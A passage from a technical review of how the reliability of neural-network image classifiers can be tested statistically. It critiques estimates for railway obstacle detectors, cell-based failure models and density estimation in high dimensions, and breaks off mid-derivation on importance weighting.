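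They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. A module then misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them, and the three modules together miss 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. With two encounters a day, the risk is 3.4 × 10^−10 per hour, nearly 300 times lower than the target. They also built a probabilistic model of a module that includes faults in the sensors and voting equipment, and found that these hardly affected the result. (Their figure for a single module, 6 × 10^−5 per hour, doesn't follow from their own inputs, which give 1.3 × 10^−4. The slip does not affect the figure for the whole system.)

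The 4% is an assumption informed by published results for image classifiers, and the researchers did not measure it on a real train. Even if every channel missed 10% of obstacles, the six together would miss 0.1^6, or one in a million, which still meets the target. If each of the six channels recognises all of 46 independently drawn obstacles, the railway can be 95% confident that all six miss rates are below 10%. On paper, those 276 test results would support a claim of one miss in a million.

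Testing that claim directly takes 3 million encounters. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that the channels fail independently, which none of the 276 results can confirm.

### Two ways to test a single network

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues calculated how many images it would take to test one channel of such a system. They offer two methods for convolutional networks, a common kind of neural network for images. One method treats the network as a closed box, and the other uses its internal structure.

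The first method is simple random sampling with n pictures of obstacles. Peleska and colleagues expect a miss rate of about 4% and want 99.9% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the measured one. They use a normal approximation for the margin e:

e = 1/(2n) + 3.09 · √(0.04 × 0.96 / n)

Setting the margin e to 0.001 gives 367,702 images. The number is so large because the margin is narrow, but the risk calculation doesn't require such a narrow margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the same formula gives about 3,800 images. Even if all six channels then had a miss rate of 5%, the calculated risk would be 1.3 × 10^−9 per hour, far below the target.

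Peleska and colleagues think the main weakness of this method is the difficulty of showing that the images are independent. A network may use features that no human would think of, so obstacles that look varied to a person may exercise only a small part of the network. This is a good reason to distrust hand-picked images, but a weaker objection to randomly drawn ones. If the encounters are drawn independently from the operational profile, the results are also independent, because the network stays the same and each result depends only on its own image.

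The second method sorts images into equivalence classes, which are meant to ensure that the test covers the network's behaviour. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing. Some classes consist of images with obstacles that the network misses, and others of images of empty tracks on which it reports an obstacle.

The tester first identifies as many classes as possible from the images used to develop the network. The tester then draws random batches of test images, each large enough to include every known class, and calculates the miss rate and its upper confidence bound from the differences between batches. If an image from an unknown class turns up, the tester has to use larger batches. As a precaution, the tester counts everything in classes not yet found as a miss.

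No public collection of real railway obstacles existed at the time, so Peleska and colleagues illustrated the method with invented numbers. They assumed ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, for a total of 330 error classes. If misses and false alarms each make up 2% of the images, about one random image in 8,250 falls into any given error class.

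It takes an average of 52,617 random draws before all 330 classes have appeared. Finding this number is known as the coupon collector's problem, after collectors who buy packets until they own every card in a series. In simulations, 90,000 images were always enough, so Peleska and colleagues chose five batches of 90,000, or 450,000 images in total. The batch size depends on how many classes there are and how rare they are, so the number of pixels could affect it only by changing the classes.

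The paper says the first method needs about 450,000 images, but its two examples assume different miss rates. At a miss rate of 2% instead of 4%, the first method would need about 188,000 images for a margin of 0.1 percentage points. The second method's margin of 0.08 percentage points is also less certain than it looks, because the batches in the example differ unusually little. With the variation that the binomial model predicts for batches of this size, the margin would be about 0.15 percentage points.

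The extra images give the tester some assurance about unknown classes. Peleska and colleagues simulated the test and concluded that a class absent from all 450,000 images must have a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000. The zero-failure formula gives a similar limit for the combined probability of all unknown classes, 1.5 in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence. Wiesbrock, discussing a method of this kind, doubts that its way of dividing up the images would work for more complex recognition systems, and notes that it relies on complete and representative training data.

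### Difficult images that defeat every detector

Neither method tests whether several channels fail together. Suppose one encounter in a thousand is difficult, perhaps because the person is wearing dark clothes at night. Each of two detectors misses 10% of the people in difficult encounters and nobody else, so each has a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Even if the detectors fail independently within the difficult encounters, both miss 1% of them. The probability that both miss the next person is therefore

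1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This is a thousand times higher than the 1 in 100 million you get by multiplying the two miss rates. Testing each detector separately would not reveal the difference, because each one does miss only one person in 10,000.

For two detectors with the same miss rate p, the general formula is

probability that both miss = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where ρ is now the correlation between the misses of the two detectors. In the example it is only 0.1. For the pair to miss no more than 2 people in 100 million, ρ would have to be 0.0001 or less.

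The railway could try to measure the overlap by counting how many of the people missed by the first detector were also missed by the second. For the pair to miss only one person in 100 million, the second detector may miss only one in 10,000 of these people. A zero-failure test of that claim requires about 30,000 misses by the first detector. Since the first detector misses only one person in 10,000, the railway would need about 300 million encounters to collect them. Testing the pair as a single system takes the same number.

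The calculation for the six-channel train also fails if the same obstacles are hard for every channel to detect. Suppose that in 1% of encounters the obstacle is so hard to see that each channel independently misses it half the time, though each channel's overall miss rate is still 4%. All six channels then miss the obstacle in 1/64 of these encounters, or about 1.6 in 10,000 of all encounters. The risk is 1.3 × 10^−5 per hour, which is 130 times the tolerable rate. The train would meet the target only if fewer than about one encounter in 13,000 involved such an obstacle.

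Gleirscher and colleagues' result depends on the independence of a module's two channels, so they propose a test for it. For each image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A standard statistical test then checks whether the two sets of marks are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

This could reveal channels that work in similar ways, but it does not measure how often they fail together. One channel might detect cars by their wheels and the other by their radiator grilles, yet both could miss a car in deep shadow. A statistical test that finds no correlation does not rule one out, and here even a correlation far too small for an ordinary test to detect can ruin the result. They treat fog, snow and sandstorms separately because they expect at least one channel to detect that its pictures have become useless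 and stop the train, but a person in dark clothes leaves the rest of the picture looking normal.

According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, so combining imperfectly trained networks does not count as protection. They therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous systems, which allows a safety case to account for such imperfections.

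A direct test of all six channels together would avoid the assumption of independence. Showing a miss rate of 1.2 in a million would take about 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss at 95% confidence, or 5.8 million at the 99.9% that Peleska and colleagues use, which is about 16 times their sample for a single channel. At two encounters a day, 1,000 trains would need a little over three years to collect 2.5 million, and they would need human drivers during that time. Redundancy makes the train safer, but it does not make a very low miss rate much easier to prove.

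### Aircraft software and road mileage

Engineers met the same obstacle in an argument that did not depend on the number of possible images. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs such as those that control aircraft, for which a common target is one failure in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a program meets this target takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

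Butler and Finelli also considered running several versions of a program written by separate teams. They argued that the versions could fail at the same time, and that measuring how often this happened would take as long as testing the combined system. They were writing about aircraft software that did not classify pictures, but the same difficulty affects the two railway detectors.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor starts with almost no prior belief about a program and it runs for a certain time without failure, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. A billion failure-free hours, or 114,000 years, would thus justify only about even odds of another billion. Anyone who wants to claim more needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developers built the program.

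Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the zero-failure calculation is 2.9957 divided by 1.09 × 10^−8, which is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure such a death rate to within 20% at the same confidence level, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and would cause about 96 deaths.

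Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so by the same calculation only 3.9 million miles without an injury are needed. The fleet would cover that distance in about two months.

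## Dividing the space of images into cells

In the tests described so far, the tester records only whether the classifier gets each image right. The reliability model of Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues also takes into account the images around each one. The tester divides the whole input space into small, non-overlapping cells, estimates a failure rate for each cell, and adds up the results. The size of the input space does matter here, because it determines the number of cells.

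### Adding up the cells

Let Opᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and let λᵢ be the failure rate among inputs from that cell. The overall failure rate is then

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells

This formula is exact because it only regroups the definition of λ. For the three-picture camera, with one picture per cell, it gives 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or 1%, as before.

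In practice the tester has to estimate both factors. For Opᵢ, the researchers fit a smooth probability density to the inputs they have collected and multiply its value at the cell's centre by the cell's volume. For λᵢ, they run the classifier on random points from the cell and count the errors. Each estimate has a mean, written E, and a variance, written V. If all the estimates are independent, then

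E[λ] = Σ E[λᵢ] · E[Opᵢ]

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² · V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² · V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] · V[Opᵢ] )

upper bound = E[λ] + z · √V[λ]

The first term of the variance reflects uncertainty about how often inputs fall in the cell, the second reflects uncertainty about the cell's failure rate, and the third combines the two. For a 97.5% upper confidence bound, z is 1.96 if the estimate of λ is roughly normally distributed.

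### Cells small enough for one label

Nobody has labelled the random points in a cell, so the tester needs another way to tell which answers are errors. The model therefore uses cells so small that every point in a cell has the same true label. One labelled example then gives the label for the whole cell.

The idea comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which calls a collection r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two digits with different labels in the MNIST training set are 0.737 apart, and the closest two photographs from different classes in CIFAR10 are 0.212 apart. Halving these distances gives r = 0.369 and r = 0.106, the values that Dong and colleagues use. They then choose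 slightly smaller regions, each containing every image that differs from a central one by at most 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR10.

A minimum measured on a finite collection can fall but not rise as the collection grows. Yang and colleagues also compared test images with training images, which gives fewer pairs, and the minimum was larger in all four collections they studied (0.812 rather than 0.737 for MNIST). For a collection of house numbers, they first had to remove three of 73,257 examples, including a duplicated picture with conflicting labels. They note that they measured the collections, not the underlying distribution. Dong and colleagues suggest updating r as new data arrive and redrawing the cells if r changes much.

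Smaller cells cannot solve the problem completely. A person can redraw a 3 step by step until it is an 8, and the right answer changes somewhere along the way. Cells that cover the whole space must also cover that point. If inputs in the same cell have different labels, the model deliberately takes the pessimistic option and sets the cell's failure rate to 1. This only helps where somebody has collected labelled inputs.

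In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a small change to an image can change its correct label. They took 100 random MNIST test images and searched for changes that would make people see a different digit. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of the people shown the result gave it the same new label. With changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, an automatic search succeeded for 21% of the images and a manual search for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

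A region of radius 0.3 around an MNIST digit often contains pictures of another digit, so the assumption that each region has one label is false. The effect on an estimated failure rate may be small, because Tramèr and colleagues searched for these pictures deliberately, and a random alteration of the same size would rarely produce one. But the error can matter for claims about every image in a region. For 87% of test images, one network provably keeps its correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the manually altered images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept its original answer when the correct one had changed.

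### An upper bound below the measured error

The Siemens problem, whose points lie in a unit square, is small enough to work through in full. The estimated r is 0.004013, and the researchers choose cells with a side of 0.004. That gives 250 cells along each edge, or 62,500 in all, each with an area of 0.000016. If the density at a cell's centre is 2, the next point lands in that cell with probability 0.000032. If the network misclassifies a quarter of the cell, the cell adds 0.000008 to the overall failure rate. Each cell takes about 0.04 seconds to evaluate, so the whole square takes about 42 minutes.

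Dong and colleagues repeated the exercise on two invented data sets, one with relatively few points and one with many.

| Data | Cells | Error on test data | Plain average of cell failure rates | Estimated λ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Few points | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Many points | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

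In all three cases, the upper bound is below the error rate measured on test data. For the Siemens problem, the network got 1.8% of test points wrong, yet the model gives 97.5% confidence that the network fails on less than 0.49%. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap unless the test set was very small. If the true rate were 0.49%, a test of 1,000 points would produce 18 or more errors only a few times in a million.

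Dong and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that the networks are robust. In their view, the model's estimate is a middle point between test error and the plain average over cells. But they assume that the data come from the operational profile, so test error already estimates λ. If a fair test puts the failure rate near 1.8%, robustness can't bring it down to 0.49%.

The most likely culprit is the way the model labels empty cells, meaning cells that contain no collected data. For these, the researchers run the network on random points from the cell and take its most common answer as the true label. They assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. If it actually gets most of a cell wrong, the vote produces the wrong label. With two classes, the model then records

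recorded failure rate = min(λᵢ, 1 − λᵢ)

A cell that the network gets entirely wrong therefore counts as perfect.

Imagine that the true border between the classes is a vertical line through the middle of the square, at 0.5, and that the network has learned to draw it at 0.518. If points are spread evenly, the network fails on the strip between the two lines, which is 1.8% of the square. The strip covers four whole columns of cells and half of a fifth. In the four whole columns, the network gives the same wrong answer everywhere, so empty cells there receive a failure rate of zero. In the fifth, the network's border runs through the middle of each cell, and the recorded failure rate is one half. If all the cells in the strip are empty, the estimate is

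250 × 0.5 / 62,500 = 0.2%

This is a ninth of the true rate. With the vote, the method measures how many cells the network's own decision boundary crosses instead of measuring errors.

Labelled points in the strip would correct some of these cells. Training points are less useful, because training has already pushed the network to get them right (its training error on the Siemens problem was 0.05%).

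Smoothing could also contribute to the gap. Misclassifications in the Siemens problem tend to occur near the middle of the square, where points are dense. The fitted density spreads each point over a distance of about 0.2, or 50 cells. If the local failure rates were right, the failing area would have to be about six times as dense as average to produce an error of 1.8%. In the fitted density it is only 1.6 times as dense, so smoothing might have hidden a narrow peak there.

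But smoothing is a poor explanation for the data set with few points. Dong and colleagues describe its profile as relatively flat, and smoothing a flat profile barely changes the result, yet the estimate is only about a tenth of the test error. The gap is smallest in the data set with many points, as one would expect if voting were the cause. Using the true labels of the empty cells in the invented data would settle whether it is. Dong and colleagues call the assumption behind voting a strong one. Where a network may have large failure regions, they suggest finding new ways to detect those regions or paying people to label more points.

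The column of variances in the original results contains a separate slip. For the Siemens problem, the estimate is 0.004891, the stated variance is 0.000004, and the upper bound is 0.004899. If 0.000004 really were the variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the bound would be

0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002 = 0.0088

If 0.000004 is the standard deviation, the formula gives 0.004899, as reported. Allowing for rounding, the other two rows also match only when read this way. The mistake is probably just in the column heading, and even the larger bound would be less than half of the measured error.

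If 0.000004 is a standard deviation, an ordinary test would need about 300 million labelled points to measure a failure rate of 0.49% that precisely. The model reaches this precision by assuming that the estimates for different cells are independent, so their errors mostly cancel out. But one collected point raises the fitted density in thousands of neighbouring cells, so their errors rise and fall together. Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it largely to keep the mathematics manageable. The variance also leaves out any bias from voting, which could put even a narrow bound in the wrong place.

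### From 62,500 cells to 10^784

For a space with d dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, cells with side s number

(1/s)^d

Cells with a side of 0.1 divide a unit square into 100 parts and a unit cube into 1,000. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so the same side length gives 10^784 cells. A CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, which gives 10^3072 cells.

Using larger cells still leaves too many of them. The distance of 0.737 between MNIST classes would allow cells with a side of 0.5, which divide each pixel's scale only into a dark half and a light half. That still gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. For CIFAR10, the distance between classes allows a side of 0.2, which gives 5^3072 cells, or about 10^2147.

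The whole MNIST collection contains 70,000 images, so at most 70,000 of the 10^784 cells contain one. Dong and colleagues expect most of the empty cells to stay empty even if more images are collected, because only a small share correspond to physically plausible images and even fewer to images that can occur in a given application. Voting, which filled the gaps between collected points in the square, would have to supply almost every label for images, nearly all of them for pictures that look like static.

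The researchers train a network to compress each MNIST image into 8 numbers and each CIFAR10 image into 16, and they estimate the probability of images in this smaller latent space. Ten divisions along each of 8 dimensions would give only 100 million cells, but as Zhao and colleagues point out in a footnote, compression doesn't reduce the number of cells in pixel space. The classifier still receives pixels, and the separation between classes is measured in pixel space. Many different pictures also compress to the same 8 numbers, and the classifier may get some right and others wrong. Compression can help to estimate how probable an image is, but it doesn't show that a latent cell has one true label or one failure rate.

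### Two shortcuts

Since nobody can evaluate 10^784 cells, Zhao and colleagues evaluated only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. Dong and colleagues report that evaluating a cell takes 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR10. At those speeds, evaluating all the selected cells would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR10.

The weakness of this shortcut is that common pictures are often the easy ones. For the three-picture camera, the two most probable pictures make up 99% of the input, and the classifier reads both correctly. A tester who looked only at these would find no failures. To get a safe upper bound, the tester has to assume that everything outside the evaluated cells fails:

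λ ≤ Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ over the evaluated cells + probability of all other cells

For the camera, the bound is 1%, which happens to be exactly right. For images, the bound is useful only if the evaluated cells contain nearly all of the probability. Even 170,000 cells may contain very little of it, because new handwritten digits rarely match old ones pixel by pixel. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along its edges and put the image in a different cell.

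Later that year Zhao (2021), in *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, described a different approach, which was to sample k cells and take a weighted average. Dong and colleagues worked it out in detail. They don't divide up the space at all, but place a region around each image in a collection, or strictly around a cleaned-up version that the compression network produces. They then choose k regions at random, with equal chances, and estimate the failure rate in each. The overall estimate is

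E[λ] = Σ wᵢ · E[λᵢ] / Σ wᵢ

where the weight wᵢ is the estimated probability of region i under the operational profile.

This formula counts the operational profile twice. The list of regions comes from collected images, which the researchers assume come from the operational profile, so common kinds of image are already on the list more often. The formula then weights them by probability as well. It would be right if the tester chose regions with equal chances from all the cells in the space, because each cell would then appear on the list once and the weights would make the common ones count for more.

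The three-picture camera shows how large the error can be. In a long run of pictures from the profile, 90% are A, 9% are B and 1% are C. If the tester also gives them weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the estimated failure rate is

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.012%

The true rate is 1%, about 80 times higher. With equal weights, the estimate would have been right.

For comparison, Dong and colleagues also calculated the average with equal weights, which they described as the result for a flat profile. That would be correct for a list of all cells, but for a list of images from use, equal weights already represent the operational profile. For a normally trained network on MNIST, the equal-weight average is higher than the test error of 2.35%, while the weighted estimate is 0.047%, about a fiftieth of the test error. They attribute the gap between the two averages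 to a very uneven profile, but double counting also distorts the estimate most when the profile is uneven. They warn that building the list from data can introduce bias, and recommend checking the list and rebuilding it if necessary, but checking the list would not correct the weights.

If the collection does not match the profile, for example because it contains equal numbers of each digit, the images need to be weighted. Each image's weight should be its probability under the profile divided by its probability of being in the collection. Here the researchers estimated the profile from the collection itself, so the two probabilities are equal and every weight should be 1.

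### Drawing cells instead of covering them

The number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions because the tester needs evidence about every cell. To show at 95% confidence that each cell has a failure rate below 1 in 100, a tester needs 299 error-free inputs per cell. That comes to about 18.7 million inputs for the Siemens square and 299 × 10^784 for MNIST. Even hitting every cell in the square once would take about 726,000 random points on average, if all 62,500 cells were equally likely.

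If the tester only wants the overall rate, the tester can draw cells at random, each with a chance equal to its probability, and then draw one input from each chosen cell according to the profile. The chance that this input causes a failure is

Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ = λ

This is the same as drawing an input from the profile directly, so 299 inputs without a failure again support a claim of 1 in 100, however many cells there are. Nobody has to list the cells or calculate their probabilities, because an image drawn from use already falls into each cell with the right probability.

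The tester can also keep the local measurements. Suppose that for each of k cells drawn in this way, the tester measures the cell's failure rate exactly instead of testing a single input. The average of these k rates estimates λ, and its variance is

V(λᵢ)/k ≤ λ(1 − λ)/k

where V(λᵢ) is the variance of the failure rate from one drawn cell to the next. The right-hand side is the variance of an ordinary test with k images. It is an upper limit because every λᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The dimension of the input doesn't appear on either side, though it may affect how much computation each cell takes.

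How much the local measurements help depends on how failures are distributed. If every cell has a failure rate of 1%, measuring one cell is enough. If the network is always wrong in cells that hold 1% of the probability and always right elsewhere, local measurements do not help. Estimating λ with a relative error of 10% then takes 9,900 cells, as many as the images needed in an ordinary test. The strip in the Siemens square is close to this second case, since the network is either always right or always wrong in most of the strip's cells.

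### Why anyone would want local evidence

Dong and colleagues look inside cells because a neural network may classify one image correctly and misclassify another that looks almost identical. They describe their model as a way of enlarging the test set. The tester creates many more test cases around each labelled image, called a seed. These cases take the seed's label, so they don't need to be labelled by hand. In the researchers' informal equation, reliability is how well a network generalises to new inputs multiplied by how robust it is around them.

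An ordinary test already counts failures on such near-identical images, in proportion to how often they arrive in use. The extra cases around each seed help when labels are scarce and the artificial changes resemble the real ones. The model assumes that all images in a small region are equally likely, but Dong and colleagues accept that real variation, such as a change in lighting, may follow another pattern. If it does, the enlarged test measures the failure rate for a different set of inputs, and adding more cases does not bring the estimate closer to λ.

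The results for images show that this can reverse a comparison. The researchers tested networks trained normally and networks trained adversarially, which means on images altered to cause errors.

| Network | Error on test images | Weighted estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
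| CIFAR10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For CIFAR10, adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated failure rate by more than two thirds. A user who receives photographs like those in the test set should prefer the normally trained network, but the adversarially trained one might do better on photographs with a lot of pixel noise. The weighting is less of a problem for CIFAR10, because Dong and colleagues found that its profile is flatter and the two averages are closer.

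Training data may also have made the estimates too optimistic. The MNIST estimates use 70,000 regions, the same as the number of images in the full dataset, and the network was trained on 60,000 of those images. If the regions include the ones around training images, most of the evidence comes from areas near images the network had already learned. The effect could be large for the adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, which misclassified only 0.13% of its training images.

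Dong and colleagues also compared their method with simple random sampling on an 11-input medical tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Simple random sampling with 100,000 samples gave an equivalent estimate, but their method found rare failures more easily when the changes to the inputs were tiny. This supports the sampling part of the method, although 11 inputs are much easier to handle than 3,072.

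### Keeping a count for every possible input

Some frequentist estimators need a sample that grows with the number of possible inputs. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) studies one used in computer security. The aim is to estimate how often the best possible attacker would fail to guess a secret, such as a key, from what a system reveals, such as its response time. This attacker knows which secret is most likely for each output and still sometimes guesses wrong, but no attacker can achieve a smaller error.

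The standard method, which Cherubin and colleagues call the frequentist one, keeps a table. For each distinct output, it counts how often each secret produced it and then picks the most frequent one. For an output that has never occurred before, the table is empty, and the method can only guess the secret that is most common overall. With N equally likely outputs and n examples, the estimated error is roughly

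R ≈ R_best · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^n) + R_guess · (1 − 1/N)^n

where R_best is the error of the best attacker and R_guess is the error from guessing without seeing the output. The factor (1 − 1/N)^n is the chance that a given output hasn't occurred in n examples. It falls to one half only when n reaches about 0.69 × N. For 10,000 outputs that takes about 6,900 examples. If every MNIST-sized image were an equally likely output, it would take about 10^1888.

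Cherubin and colleagues found the same dependence on N in simulated systems with 100 secrets and different numbers of outputs. They adjusted the noise to keep the best attacker's error the same, then counted the examples each method needed to get within 10% of that error. The alternative method bases its guess on the examples whose outputs are closest to the new one, so it doesn't need an example with the same output.

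| Possible outputs | Examples needed with a table | Examples needed with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,679 | 2,505 |
| 10,000 | 85,912 | 11,197 |
| 100,000 | more than 500,000 | 2,967 |

Nearest neighbours work well here because similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, much as similar images tend to have the same label. But when Cherubin and colleagues built a system in which adjacent outputs always came from different secrets, the simplest nearest-neighbour method needed more examples than the table to get within 5% (29,863 versus 22,908). They also cite a theorem that no method is best for every possible system.

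A table of images would have the same problem as the table of outputs. New photographs almost never match old ones exactly, so nearly every entry would be empty and nearly every answer a guess. A tester would need such a table to find the best possible answer for each image, but not to measure the failure rate of a finished classifier, because the classifier already supplies an answer for every image.

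## An underwater vehicle's camera and the distribution of its images

Operators of wind farms and oil rigs increasingly use robotic vehicles to inspect their underwater pipes and cables. Dong and colleagues simulated one such vehicle, which has a stereo camera, follows a set route through a tank, inspects the objects it finds and docks in a cage. A neural network has to recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and the cage. If the network mistakes one kind of object for another, the vehicle may come too close to the object or hit it.

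Each image has 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. To estimate the network's failure rate, Dong and colleagues used the method they had applied to MNIST and CIFAR10, which weights small regions of the input space by how likely inputs are to fall in them during use. They therefore needed the distribution of the vehicle's images, which they had to estimate from a sample. This task, called density estimation, gets much harder as the input dimension rises.

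### From 196,608 numbers to eight

Dong and colleagues first trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a short code and one that rebuilds the image from that code. The code had eight numbers, so every image became a point in an eight-dimensional latent space. They estimated the density of these points and turned the codes back into pictures. The region around each picture contains every image that differs from it by at most 0.06 in each of its 196,608 numbers. The estimated failure rate is again a weighted average over randomly chosen regions.

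The results appear only as curves, with no figure for the final failure rate. The estimated profile was fairly flat, so the weights made little difference. This flatness also limits the error from counting the profile twice, a fault this average shares with the one for MNIST. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate, but the network's average precision, a standard score for object detectors, fell from 91.7% to 85.4% on test images. For the docking cage it fell from 91.1% to 71.5%. On a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision from 98.8% to 80.1%, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large drop can make a network less reliable.

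According to the paper, the compression keeps the essential features of the objects and blurs the less important background, with a reconstruction loss of 0.003 on test images. If this is a mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical brightness value in the rebuilt image is off by about 0.055. A region excludes any image with even one value off by more than 0.06, so an image with a sharp background will usually lie outside the region built around its own blurred copy. In that case, the method tests the network mostly on blurred pictures rather than the ones the camera took.

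The background may also affect the network more than it would a person. Drifting silt or a patch of glare could make the network fail, and an eight-number code may not record either.

### Why more dimensions need more points

To estimate the density, Dong and colleagues used kernel density estimation. The method places a small smooth hill on each collected point and adds up the hills, so the estimate is high where points crowd together. For n points X₁ to Xₙ in d dimensions, the estimated density at x is

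f(x) = 1/(n · h^d) · Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/h)

where K is the shape of the hill and h, the bandwidth, is its width. Wide hills flatten real peaks and fill in real valleys. Narrow hills avoid this, but then only a few points contribute to the estimate at any one place, and chance has a large effect. For a smooth density, the two errors add up to roughly

mean squared error ≈ A · h⁴ + B / (n · h^d)

where A and B depend on the density and the shape of the hill. The second term contains h^d because a neighbourhood of width h holds a number of points proportional to n · h^d. The best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+4)), and the error then falls as

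mean squared error ∝ n^(−4/(d+4))

To halve the typical error, which is the square root of this quantity, the tester needs 2^((d+4)/2) times as many points. With d = 0 the factor is 4, the same as for estimating an ordinary failure rate. In one dimension it is 5.7, in eight it is 64, and in 784 it is about 10^118. For the vehicle's uncompressed images, the factor has more than 29,000 digits.

*Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (Silverman, 1986) has a well-known table of the sample sizes needed to estimate the density of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve extended to d dimensions. The sample must be large enough to bring the relative mean squared error at the centre below 0.1. This corresponds to a typical error of about 32%, so the standard is not very demanding.

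| Dimensions | Points needed | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 19 | 8 times |
| 5 | 768 | 23 times |
| 8 | 43,700 | 64 times |
| 10 | 842,000 | 128 times |

The vehicle's latent space has eight dimensions, so the tester needs about 43,700 images, which a simulator can easily supply. The same calculation for 16 dimensions, the number Dong and colleagues used for CIFAR10, gives about 15 billion images, but CIFAR10 has only 60,000. The relative error is larger away from the centre, where points are sparser. Some of these errors cancel when the tester averages over many regions, but the flattening of peaks happens everywhere and doesn't cancel in the same way.

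The best bandwidth also grows with the dimension. Quantargo's *Bandwidth selector for multivariate kernel density estimation* gives a rule of thumb from Silverman's book. For 70,000 points, the size of MNIST, the rule sets the width of each hill at 0.11 standard deviations in one dimension, 0.37 in eight, and 0.98 in 784, where each hill is nearly as wide as the whole data set. Changing the measure of error doesn't help much, because Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that the best bandwidth at a point is nearly the same for absolute and squared errors in every dimension.

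### When a tester needs a density

A random sample from use already contains common and rare images in the right proportions, so a tester who only wants the overall failure rate doesn't need a density unless the test images come from somewhere else. In that case, the tester needs a density or at least a set of weights. The vehicle's developers collected training images in a simulated pool that was larger than the tank used for the missions, so that objects could be farther apart. Neither the pool nor the tank is the open sea, but images from the sea are relatively easy to collect if nobody has to label them, and Dong and colleagues point out that estimating a profile doesn't require labels. A tester could easily end up with many labelled images from a pool and many unlabelled ones from where the vehicle works.

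Wiesbrock's cats and dogs are the simplest version of this problem: the two testers measured 94% and 86%, when the accuracy in use was 90.7%. To correct this, each tester multiplies every result by an importance weight, the image's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. For the tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs, the weights are

cat: (4/7) / 0.9 = 0.63

dog: (3/7) / 0.1 = 4.29

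The weighted accuracy is then 90.7%, but the correction makes the estimate less precise because 100 dogs now account for 43% of the result. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

which gives about 455 for this tester and 288 for the one with 900 dogs, although each tested 1,000 images. The formula is exact only if failures are unrelated to the weights. For the tester with 900 cats, the real loss is larger, because the classifier fails more often on the heavily weighted dogs.

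### How the cost of weighting grows

With cats and dogs, two known proportions are enough to calculate the weights. When the difference between test and use is spread over all the pixels, the tester needs a weight for every possible image:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p is the density in use and q the density in the test. The weighted failures still average out to λ, because

∫ I(x) · w(x) · q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) · p(x) dx = λ

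If failures are unrelated to the weights w and λ is small, the required sample size is multiplied by the average of w² over the test distribution.

This factor is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Take a single number that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the test, and suppose its mean in use is δ. The weight is then

w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2)

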